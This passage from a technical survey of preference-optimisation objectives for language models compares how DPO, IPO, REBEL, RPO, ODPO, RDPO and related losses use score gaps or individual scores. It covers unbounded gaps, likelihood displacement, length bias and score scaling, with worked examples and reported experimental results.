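At the correct gap, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the gap is still 88% as large as it was at the start. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

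Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley–Terry model. If one response always beats another, the model can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite score gap. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore weakens as preferences become more certain, and with complete certainty it has no effect on the solution.

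Human disagreement would normally keep the gap finite. If raters prefer a response 80% of the time, the gap is only 1.39. But each pair is usually compared only once, so every preference looks certain. Even three comparisons at that 80% rate would all favor the better response 51% of the time. Labels made from stored scores are the extreme case, because a script always picks the same winner.

To isolate the effect, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies with three possible responses on a complete ranking of the three. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. In the four-response example, the same outcome would mean always answering with D, which gives a net value of 0.67, lower than any of the thresholds gives. They also note that a response that never wins a comparison ends up with zero probability. In a dataset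 with one pair per prompt, every rejected response is in this position.

Ordinary training stops while the gaps are still finite. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can slow the approach to the degenerate policy but cannot change where training is heading. The number of steps and the learning rate therefore partly determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, which the KL penalty was supposed to control. Fitting a separate reward model first gives some protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such models underfit preferences that are certain and so give them finite gaps. DPO loses this accidental benefit because it skips the reward model.

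Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation or IPO, replaces the open-ended push with a fixed target. For a pair with a recorded winner, the loss is proportional to

$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is again the implicit reward. Training now stops at a gap of one half, and a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference. Applied to all six pairs in the example, IPO's optimal policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.017, 0.059, 0.206 and 0.718. Its net value is 0.748, almost as good as with raw scores.

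That result is largely a coincidence. The six pairs each have a target gap of one half, and these targets can't all be met at once. The best fit spaces neighbouring responses 0.25 apart, which happens to be the average spacing of the scores in the example. If the four scores were ten times closer together, the pairs and IPO's policy would stay the same, but the ideal policy would barely differ from the reference. A fixed target keeps gaps from growing without limit, but it is the same for every pair, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

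### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Raising or lowering both implicit rewards by the same amount leaves the DPO loss unchanged. A pair therefore contains no information about whether both responses are good, both are bad or there is one of each. Training can also lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

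Fisch and colleagues consider the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. For the pair "D over A", a policy that answers with D one time in a thousand and otherwise produces text that nobody scored fits the label as well as one that always answers with D. In a simple model they study that ignores word order, every training step lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability when the two responses differ by more than one word. Probability moves to texts that repeat a single word, the one most overrepresented in the chosen response compared with the rejected one.

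The effect is less extreme in real language models, but the chosen response often does lose probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the process in a model that handles images and text, and found that the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the chosen response's loss of probability to a few outlier tokens whose own probabilities collapse.

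Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and examine where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiments, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked it to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

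Their explanation starts from the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token. Training on a pair of single tokens pushes the model's internal state along the difference between their vectors, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point the same way. Suppose the vectors had just two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its state along (0, −1). The shared negation cancels, and the remaining push away from emphasis favours "Yes" more than "No". For longer responses, the theory also involves the model's internal states along the text, and it predicts that pairs with similar states cause the most displacement. This held on UltraFeedback, where training on very similar pairs sharply lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training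 on dissimilar pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect.

In the most worrying case, training meant only to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and preferred refusals to compliant answers. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model's scores determined the preferred one. The starting models already refused fairly often, so on more than 70% of prompts the label forced a choice between two acceptable refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

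Picking the winners of tied pairs at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals did not cause the drop in refusal rates. Labeling each response separately would have marked both refusals "good", but pairing them made one a rejected response. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but improved refusal rates less.

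Knowing the score gap would not fully fix this. The analysis by Razin and colleagues covers any loss that depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, including IPO and REBEL. REBEL fits the gap between two scores, so two nearly equal refusals would get only a weak push, which should limit the damage. But a gap of 0.1 gives REBEL the same target whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

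How much displacement matters depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the probability lost by the chosen response usually goes to responses about as good. Displacement does more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO hurt mathematical and reasoning ability, and argues that when only a few responses are correct, probability taken from one of them is likely to go to a wrong answer.

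Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. In the four-response example, a script would label C as chosen over B, but the optimal policy lowers the probability of both. Matrenok and colleagues score each response by the share of the reference policy's responses that it equals or beats. They show that with these scores, only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses should gain probability at β = 0.1, and only the top 5% at β = 0.01.

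Their training runs followed this pattern. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses averaged 0.91 on this scale and the rejected ones 0.45. With QRPO, a method that fits each response's own score, the chosen responses gained probability at β = 0.1 and lost it at 0.01 and below. So a falling probability does not by itself show that something is wrong. Scores have the advantage of setting a level at which the fall should stop, which a pair label does not do. Even so, Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at a very small β, 0.0003, where almost every training response should lose probability. These runs improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply, probably because little controlled where the lost probability went.

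### A length bias that returns

Converting scores to labels can also undo corrections built into the scores. Raters and reward models tend to favour long responses, and models trained on their feedback become wordy. Matrenok and colleagues took the feedback for four methods from ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had trained it to counteract this bias. REBEL and QRPO used its numerical scores, while DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that corrects for length in its loss) used only the rankings.

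When models trained with DPO or SimPO wrote several responses to the same prompt, the longer ones tended to have higher implicit rewards. This trend was much weaker or absent with REBEL and QRPO. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average, but their implicit rewards were just as strongly related to length.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the sizes of the scores carried the correction for length, and that converting them to binary preferences removed it. For example, suppose the longer response wins three comparisons by 0.1 each and loses a fourth by 0.3. The average score gap is zero, but three of the four labels favour the longer response, so a model trained on them with DPO would learn that longer is usually better.

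The experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause. REBEL and QRPO also differ from DPO and SimPO in aiming for finite targets, and a loss that keeps widening gaps could amplify a slight length trend that the other losses would not. Running REBEL with the same gap for every pair would separate the two explanations. A weaker trend also doesn't always mean shorter answers. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but only 49.8% after adjustment for length. That 16-point drop was the largest for any method in the study and suggests that the model's answers were long.

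Fisch and colleagues tested a related case, in which the choice of training pairs was biased. They relabeled every pair in a summarisation dataset with one reward model, which served as the true standard, and selected sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of the pairs, depending on the set. They trained policies directly on the labels with DPO and IPO. With a third method, distilled DPO, they first fitted a new reward model to the same labels and then trained the policy to match that model's score gaps.

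The distilled policy earned significantly higher true scores than both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and also when it won more than 60% of the time. All three methods learned from the same biased labels, so the advantage cannot have come from better information about the summaries. It fits the account of runaway gaps, since a reward model's outputs are finite. But IPO's targets are finite too, and IPO still did worse, so matching gaps that vary from pair to pair may also have helped. Without an artificial bias, the benefit was small. On a dataset of requests for help, the distilled policy beat the starting model 65.6% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time, and in direct comparisons each won 48.2%.

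## Which objectives use the score gap between two responses?

Distilled DPO belongs to a family of objectives that keep the size of a score gap as well as its sign. All of them rely on the cancellation of $Z(x)$. For two responses to one prompt, write $u$ for the gap between their implicit rewards and $g$ for the gap between their scores:

$$u=\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2),\qquad g=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

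The optimal policy has $u=g$ for every pair. DPO uses only the sign of $g$, which does the most harm when the scores are tied. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two responses' scores are tied in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. DPO trains the policy to separate the responses in these pairs as strongly as in any other.

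In the running example, the score gap is 0.75 for "D over A" and 0.25 for "D over C". Dividing each gap by β = 0.2 gives the difference in log ratios under the optimal policy, which is 3.75 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. D should therefore be 43 times as likely as A but only 3.5 times as likely as C. DPO treats the two pairs alike. IPO gives both a gap of 0.5, or a log-ratio difference of 2.5, so its target makes D 12 times as likely as each of A and C.

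### Fitting the gap by least squares

The most direct loss is the squared difference between $u$ and $g$. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, arrived at it while looking for a simpler replacement for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs four large models in memory at once. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

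Here $1/\eta$ has the same role as β, and $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$. In each round, REBEL samples one response from $\pi_t$ and takes the other from $\pi_t$ or from a fixed dataset. It then fits the policy to the score gaps, and the fitted policy becomes the reference for the next round.

Because the reference changes between rounds, the number of rounds also controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. If every round fits its gaps exactly, $T$ rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by $T$. In the example, D's probability would be 67% after one round at β = 0.2 and 90% after two. Gao and colleagues show that exact fitting reproduces mirror descent, an optimisation method whose shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

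Gao and colleagues report that REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO on a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REBEL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses responses generated during training, so we cannot attribute its lead over DPO to the score gaps alone.

Distilled DPO uses the same squared loss with a fixed reference policy and a fixed set of responses. The developer can compute all the scores once, before training, with a reward model much larger than the policy. The pairs need no labels, since swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both $u$ and $g$ and leaves the loss unchanged. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any finite scores, a policy that minimises the loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective. The proof requires data that cover every pair of possible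 responses, which no real dataset does.

Unlike IPO's fixed targets, score gaps add up across pairs. Suppose IPO trains only on the neighbouring pairs "B over A", "C over B" and "D over C". Each pair gets a gap of 0.5, so D finishes 1.5 above A. A result of Fisch and colleagues implies that adding the other three pairs cuts this to 0.75, even though they only confirm the order. With score gaps as targets, D finishes 0.75 above A whether training uses three pairs or all six, because the gaps between neighbours are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25.

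Because a wrong score produces a wrong target, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets of the data with different length biases. For each batch, the policy is trained to fit the score gaps of whichever reward model it already matches best, and an additional KL term keeps it near the reference policy. When the shorter summary won at least half of the training comparisons, this version generally did better than any method with a single reward model. On the dataset of requests for help, it won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

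### Comparing win probabilities instead

Squared error is only one way to measure the distance between $u$ and $g$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a general loss, RPO, that works with any distance and multiplies the scores by a constant η, which is unrelated to the η in REBEL. Nvidia first used RPO to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. That version converts both gaps into win probabilities with the sigmoid and measures the KL divergence between them:

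$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\eta g)\log\frac{\sigma(\eta g)}{\sigma(u)}+\big(1-\sigma(\eta g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(\eta g)}{1-\sigma(u)}\Big].$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(u)-\sigma(\eta g)$, so training stops when $u=\eta g$, as with the squared distance. The two losses differ in how they treat wide gaps. If a judge overstates a gap of 5 as 10, the size of the squared loss's slope for that pair doubles at the start of training, while that of the KL loss rises only from 0.493 to 0.500 (with $\eta=1$). The KL loss is therefore less sensitive to extreme scores, but it also retains little information about the size of wide gaps. DPO is the limiting case in which every winner has an infinite score gap, so $\sigma(\eta g)$ is 1.

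$\sigma(\eta g)$ can also serve as a soft label $\hat p$, the probability that the first response wins. A developer could instead estimate $\hat p$ from a vote among several raters. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages DPO's loss with the first response as the winner and its loss with the second as the winner, using weights $\hat p$ and $1-\hat p$. This average equals the KL version of RPO, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

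### Weights and margins

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of soft labels. Its method, GDPO, replaces the winner's probability in the DPO loss with the geometric average $\pi(y_1|x)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2|x)^{1-\hat p}$ and swaps the exponents for the loser. The exponents combine, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,u\big)\big].$$

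A pair with $\hat p=0.5$ has a weight of 0, and a pair with $\hat p=1$ is treated as it is in DPO. If $\hat p=\sigma(g)$, "D over A" has a weight of 0.36 because its $\hat p$ is 0.68, and "D over C" has a weight of 0.12 because its $\hat p$ is 0.56.

GDPO and cDPO start with the same push on each pair, 0.18 and 0.06, but cDPO stops at the correct gap while GDPO keeps widening it. When "D over A" reaches a gap of 0.75, GDPO's push is still 87% of its initial value. GDPO therefore slows the unlimited growth of the gap that DPO produces on close pairs, but doesn't prevent it. The corresponding version of IPO multiplies each pair's squared loss by $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which gives close pairs less weight but leaves every target at 0.5.

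The argument for GDPO over cDPO rests partly on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and training data concentrated around two of them. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action was in the low-reward region where much of the data lay. DPO and GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. However, a policy that stays close to its reference should keep some probability in that region, and a smaller β would have moved cDPO's policy out of it. The example seems to show that DPO and GDPO exaggerate rewards, which helps if the KL penalty was too strong. In tests on language models, with soft labels from another model, GDPO's advantage over both binary labels and cDPO was largest where the typical label was only moderately confident.

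A gap can also set a margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call their method ODPO and use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\alpha f(g))\big],$$

where $y_1$ is the preferred response, $f$ is an increasing function and α sets how much the margin matters. To derive it, they add random noise to each implicit reward. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the noisy gap exceeds zero with probability $\sigma(u)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model, and exceeds a margin $m$ with probability $\sigma(u-m)$. DPO maximises the first probability and ODPO the second. Setting α = 0 gives DPO again.

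With α = 1 and $f(g)=g$, the initial push is 0.68 on "D over A" and 0.56 on "D over C". Both pushes are still 0.5 when the gaps are correct, so ODPO treats the margin as a minimum and keeps widening the gap past it. But it preserves some information about magnitude, because the two pushes are equal whenever the gap for "D over A" is 0.5 wider than the gap for "D over C", and 0.5 is the true gap between C and A.

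Amini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the scores. They ran DPO and ODPO at many settings and kept the runs that no other run beat on both average reward and closeness to the starting model. All of these runs used ODPO when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% did when there were 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, ODPO's share was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. These shares don't show how far ahead ODPO was. In summarisation, where the margins came from human ratings, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average over sampling temperatures.

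### Adding the ranking back

Viano and colleagues consider data that contain both a ranking and a rating gap for each pair. They assume that the ranking depends on a hidden reward $r$, and that the rating $\hat r$ approximates it. Their main method, RDPO, adds the rating to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

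The standard solution now has both quantities in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\Big).$$

Solving for the hidden reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Subtracting the rejected response's equation from the chosen one's removes $Z$. Putting the resulting gap into the Bradley–Terry model, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss, in which $g$ is the rating gap:

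$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)\Big].$$

This is ODPO's loss with $f(g)=g$ and $\alpha=\beta/\beta_1$, reached by a different route.

A small $\beta_1$ suits ratings that are trusted, and a very large one turns RDPO into DPO. At $\beta_1=\beta$, the rating counts as much as the hidden reward. If the two agree, RDPO counts the same reward twice, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the example, D would get 90% instead of 67%. That result also requires noisy rankings. If a script ranks the responses by the same ratings, the winner is certain, and training keeps raising its probability relative to the loser's without limit.

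RIPO makes the corresponding change to IPO, with the squared loss $(u-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g-\frac12)^2$. Its targets are finite but jump at a tie. With $\beta_1=\beta$, the target gap is 0.51 for a response that wins by 0.01 and −0.51 for one that loses by 0.01.

ML-RDPO comes from a statistical model of the data instead of a new objective. It treats the ranking and the rating gap as two independent measurements of the true gap, $\Delta$. The ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the rating gap is normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance $V$. Independence means that the log-likelihoods add:

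$$\log p(\text{ranking},g)=\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{(g-\Delta)^2}{2V}+\text{constant}.$$

Replacing $\Delta$ with the implicit reward gap and changing the sign gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(u)+\frac{(g-u)^2}{2V}\Big].$$

The loss is the sum of DPO's loss and Distilled DPO's, with a weight that depends on $V$. A small variance means the ratings are trustworthy, so the squared term dominates. Because the two terms are separate, the developer can drop the squared term for any pair without a rating. RDPO needs a gap for every pair, so the developer would have to estimate the missing ones.

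The table compares the losses on the two example pairs, with $\beta_1=\beta$, $V=1$ and all optional scaling constants set to 1. The push is the slope of the loss at the start of training, with every squared loss halved so that the slopes are comparable.

| Loss | Push on D over A | Push on D over C | Final gap, D over A | Final gap, D over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | unlimited | unlimited |
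| IPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDPO | 0.18 | 0.06 | unlimited | unlimited |
| ODPO and RDPO | 0.68 | 0.56 | unlimited | unlimited |
| RPO (KL) and cDPO | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| REBEL and Distilled DPO | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| RIPO | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| ML-RDPO | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.60 |

With $V=0.01$, ML-RDPO's final gaps would be 0.753 and 0.254, almost exactly the score gaps.

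Nath and colleagues' method, DRDO, also combines the two signals. The policy learns both to reproduce a reward model's score gaps and to prefer the chosen responses. DRDO has no reference policy, so its gaps no longer correspond to a KL penalty of known strength. Nath and colleagues report higher average rewards with DRDO than with DPO or Fisch and colleagues' ensemble method.

### Do the gaps help in practice?

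The results of the cleanest comparison, by Sun and colleagues, are not encouraging. They treated one reward model as the true standard and used it both to score the training responses and to judge the trained models, so the training scores contained no error by that standard. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval's prompts.

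| Offline loss | Uses the gap? | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | no | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| KTO | no | 62.8% | 68.2% |
| RPO with KL divergence | yes | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO with squared distance | yes | 62.8% | 73.7% |

The KL version did about as well as DPO. It turns into DPO when η is large, so a well-tuned version ought to do at least that well, and the gaps evidently added little. The squared version, which is Distilled DPO, was nine points behind DPO at both sizes. By contrast, CDPO, which uses a similar squared loss, earned much more reward than DPO in Whitfill and Slocum's simulated run. Noisy scores can't explain Distilled DPO's poor result. A few very wide gaps may have dominated the squared loss, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Training on four responses per prompt instead of two made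 no significant difference to either version of RPO.

Viano and colleagues got better results from using score gaps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on the binarised UltraFeedback pairs, adding back the gaps between GPT-4's ratings. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. On ArenaHard, RDPO had the highest win rate for all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO was best for Llama. None of the methods that used only rankings (DPO, IPO and SimPO) or only ratings (Distilled DPO) had the highest win rate for any model on either benchmark.

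Both new methods depended heavily on their settings. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each constant on Zephyr, with β = 0.1, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval:

| $\beta_1$ in RDPO | Win rate | $V$ in ML-RDPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

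The model's win rate was 15.1% before this training, and most of the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Viano and colleagues describe the results as win rates against the starting model, but the starting model's 15.1% implies another opponent, presumably GPT-4. The best value of $V$ corresponds to a rating error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which is implausibly small for a language-model judge. In practice, $V$ seems to work more as a tuning weight than as an estimate of the error in the ratings.

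The table also gives reason to doubt the main comparison. RDPO with $\beta_1=1$ has a margin of only a tenth of the rating gap, so it is nearly DPO, and it made the model worse. Viano and colleagues ran most methods at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but lowered it for IPO and Distilled DPO to get good results. DPO may also have needed a lower rate, in which case RDPO's lead over it is partly due to tuning. They also chose $\beta_1$ and $V$ by Zephyr's performance on AlpacaEval, so Zephyr's later results on that benchmark are probably a little too high.

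In their experiments on smaller models, they retuned the competing methods, which partly answers this objection. RDPO was clearly the best method at 1.7 billion parameters, level with RPO and RIPO at 360 million, and third behind them at 135 million. The best $\beta_1$ for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.005, twenty times smaller than for Zephyr. Their theory doesn't predict that the right amount of trust in the ratings should depend on model size.

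To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the Llama model's training pairs. As the share of swapped pairs rose, RDPO's win rate fell quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect, and for all three models the larger $\beta_1$ did better when the noise was strong. On Mistral, ML-RDPO remained better than DPO when half the pairs had no rating.

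The swapping test changed only the ratings and left the rankings unchanged. If a developer derives the rankings from the scores, one bad score would corrupt both. ML-RDPO's assumption that ratings and rankings are independent would also fail. In the binarised UltraFeedback data, GPT-4's ratings determine the ranking, so the ranking is not an independent measurement. Where RDPO and ML-RDPO beat Distilled DPO on these data, the ranking term must have helped for some other reason, perhaps by changing how the optimiser behaves.

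### Choosing pairs by their gap

Mohsin and colleagues' continuous-utility DPO uses scores mainly to select training pairs. A 7-billion-parameter judge rates each solution's correctness, efficiency and coherence, and the score is a weighted average of the three. The first of two training phases teaches the model to choose a strategy, using 3,150 pairs that compare the best solution with the others. For the second phase, a model repairs solutions that scored below 0.4, and the training pairs compare solutions that use the same strategy. In 45% of these pairs, the scores differ by at least 0.30. In another 25%, they differ by less than 0.15, so that the model also learns small improvements.

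The loss Mohsin and colleagues give is ordinary DPO, which doesn't contain the score gap $g$. They prove that the implicit reward gap still equals the score gap at the optimum, but the proof requires the winner to be drawn at random with probability $\sigma(g)$. Their procedure always marks the higher-scoring solution as the winner, and in that case DPO has no finite optimum. They do report a close linear relation between implicit rewards and scores after training ($R^2=0.97$), but the theorem doesn't explain this result for data labeled this way.

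The method raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on DeepMath from 64.2% to 69.8%. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the model reached 79.2%, compared with 76.1% for DPO with binary labels and 74.3% without further training. The repaired solutions and the separate training in choosing strategies may account for much of these gains, so the results are weak evidence about whether magnitudes help.

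### The scale of the scores

Only the ratio $g/\beta$ matters in the least-squares losses and in the formula for the optimal policy. With $\beta$ fixed, multiplying the example's scores by ten would raise D's optimal probability from 67% to more than 99.99%, and dividing them by ten would lower it to 29%.

The units of the scores can easily produce extreme targets. With β = 0.1, a gap of one rating point requires a log-ratio difference of 10, which changes the two responses' relative probability by a factor of 22,000. If the change is spread evenly over two 200-token responses, each token's probability changes by only about 2.5%, but over two ten-token responses, each changes by a factor of 1.65.

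RPO's KL version responds to scale differently. If the scores were ten times larger, its initial pushes on "D over A" and "D over C" would be 0.50 and 0.42, nearly the same as DPO's. If they were ten times smaller, the pushes would be 0.019 and 0.006. The constant η therefore determines how much information about the size of the score gap is kept, and most of it is lost if η is too large.

Tuning β or η is enough if all the scores share one scale, but not if the scale varies between prompts. Suppose a judge's scores range from 0.2 to 0.95 on programming tasks but only from 0.5 to 0.65 on conversation. The target gaps in a least-squares loss are then five times as wide on programming, and no single β can change that ratio. The ratio is appropriate if the conversational responses really are closer in quality, but not if the judge merely uses a narrower range of scores for conversation. Dividing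 each prompt's scores by their standard deviation would correct for the narrower range, but would also erase real differences between prompts in how much the choice of response matters.

### What a gap still hides

Like a preference label, a score gap doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Viano and colleagues point out that a model should imitate two good responses and unlearn two bad ones.

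Adding more pairs helps only partly. Fitting all six score gaps in the example fixes the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D, but if other responses were possible, the four could still have a combined probability of only 1%. Fisch and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out, but only by assuming that the data cover every possible response.

The Nemotron developers trained on about 300,000 examples, filtering the chosen responses only loosely for quality. According to Viano and colleagues, the developers concluded that a bad chosen response does no harm when paired with an even worse one, because the training data includes its low rating. But RPO's loss uses only the gap between the two ratings. On a five-point scale, a 3 chosen over a 1 is treated the same as a 5 chosen over a 3, so the ratings can prevent this harm only if pairs with a poor chosen response also tend to have narrow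 gaps. Viano and colleagues' own methods have the same limitation, and their paper leaves open how to make full use of the individual ratings when they are available.

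## Which objectives use each response's own score?

A score gap leaves open whether a response should gain or lose probability at all. The formula for the optimal policy settles that question for each response separately:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The right side is the response's target. In the running example, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 0.752, only D has a positive target and should gain probability. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels in pairwise objectives, but not in objectives that fit one response at a time. Researchers have handled it by finding losses that work without it, estimating it from a few scored responses, training a second network to predict it, and transforming the scores so that a simple formula gives its value.

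### Weighting imitation by the score

The oldest method needs no value for $Z(x)$. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007 for controlling robots. Applied to a language model, it is ordinary imitation of responses sampled from the reference policy, except that each response counts in proportion to the exponential of its score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

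This loss comes from minimizing the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, which equals the loss divided by $Z(x)$, plus a constant. On any one prompt, dividing by $Z(x)$ scales all the weights equally, so the best policy stays the same. In the example, D counts 43 times as much as A and 3.5 times as much as C, whereas a filter at 0.65 would drop A and count C and D equally.

Ignoring $Z(x)$ does change how much each prompt counts. If another prompt's scores were all 0.3 higher, its responses would weigh 4.5 times as much, and a model of limited capacity would fit the lower-scoring prompt less well. Advantage-weighted regression, a 2019 successor, reduces this problem by exponentiating the advantage instead of the raw score. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) adapts the method to language models trained with an AI judge's scores. It adds KL penalties towards both the fixed reference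 policy and the policy that generated the latest responses, and $Z(x)$ still drops out as a constant.

Every weight is positive, so training pushes up the probability of every recorded response, and a poor response becomes less likely only when better responses to the same prompt gain more. If C were the only recorded response to its prompt, the loss would be lowest for a model that always answered that prompt with C, even though the optimal policy makes C less likely. A small β also wastes data. Measured by effective sample size, the four weighted responses are worth about two equally weighted ones at β = 0.2 and only one at β = 0.05, where training amounts to imitating D.

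Matrenok and colleagues used this extreme case, imitation of only the best responses, as a baseline. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% on Magpie-Air, a dataset of responses from a stronger model. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are generally worse than the model's own, it lowered the win rate to 9.8%. Imitating correct solutions to LeetCode programming problems also slightly lowered the average pass rate, from 20.9% to 18.8%. A moderate β might have done better, but any form of imitation needs recorded responses that are worth copying.

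### Estimating Z from several scored responses

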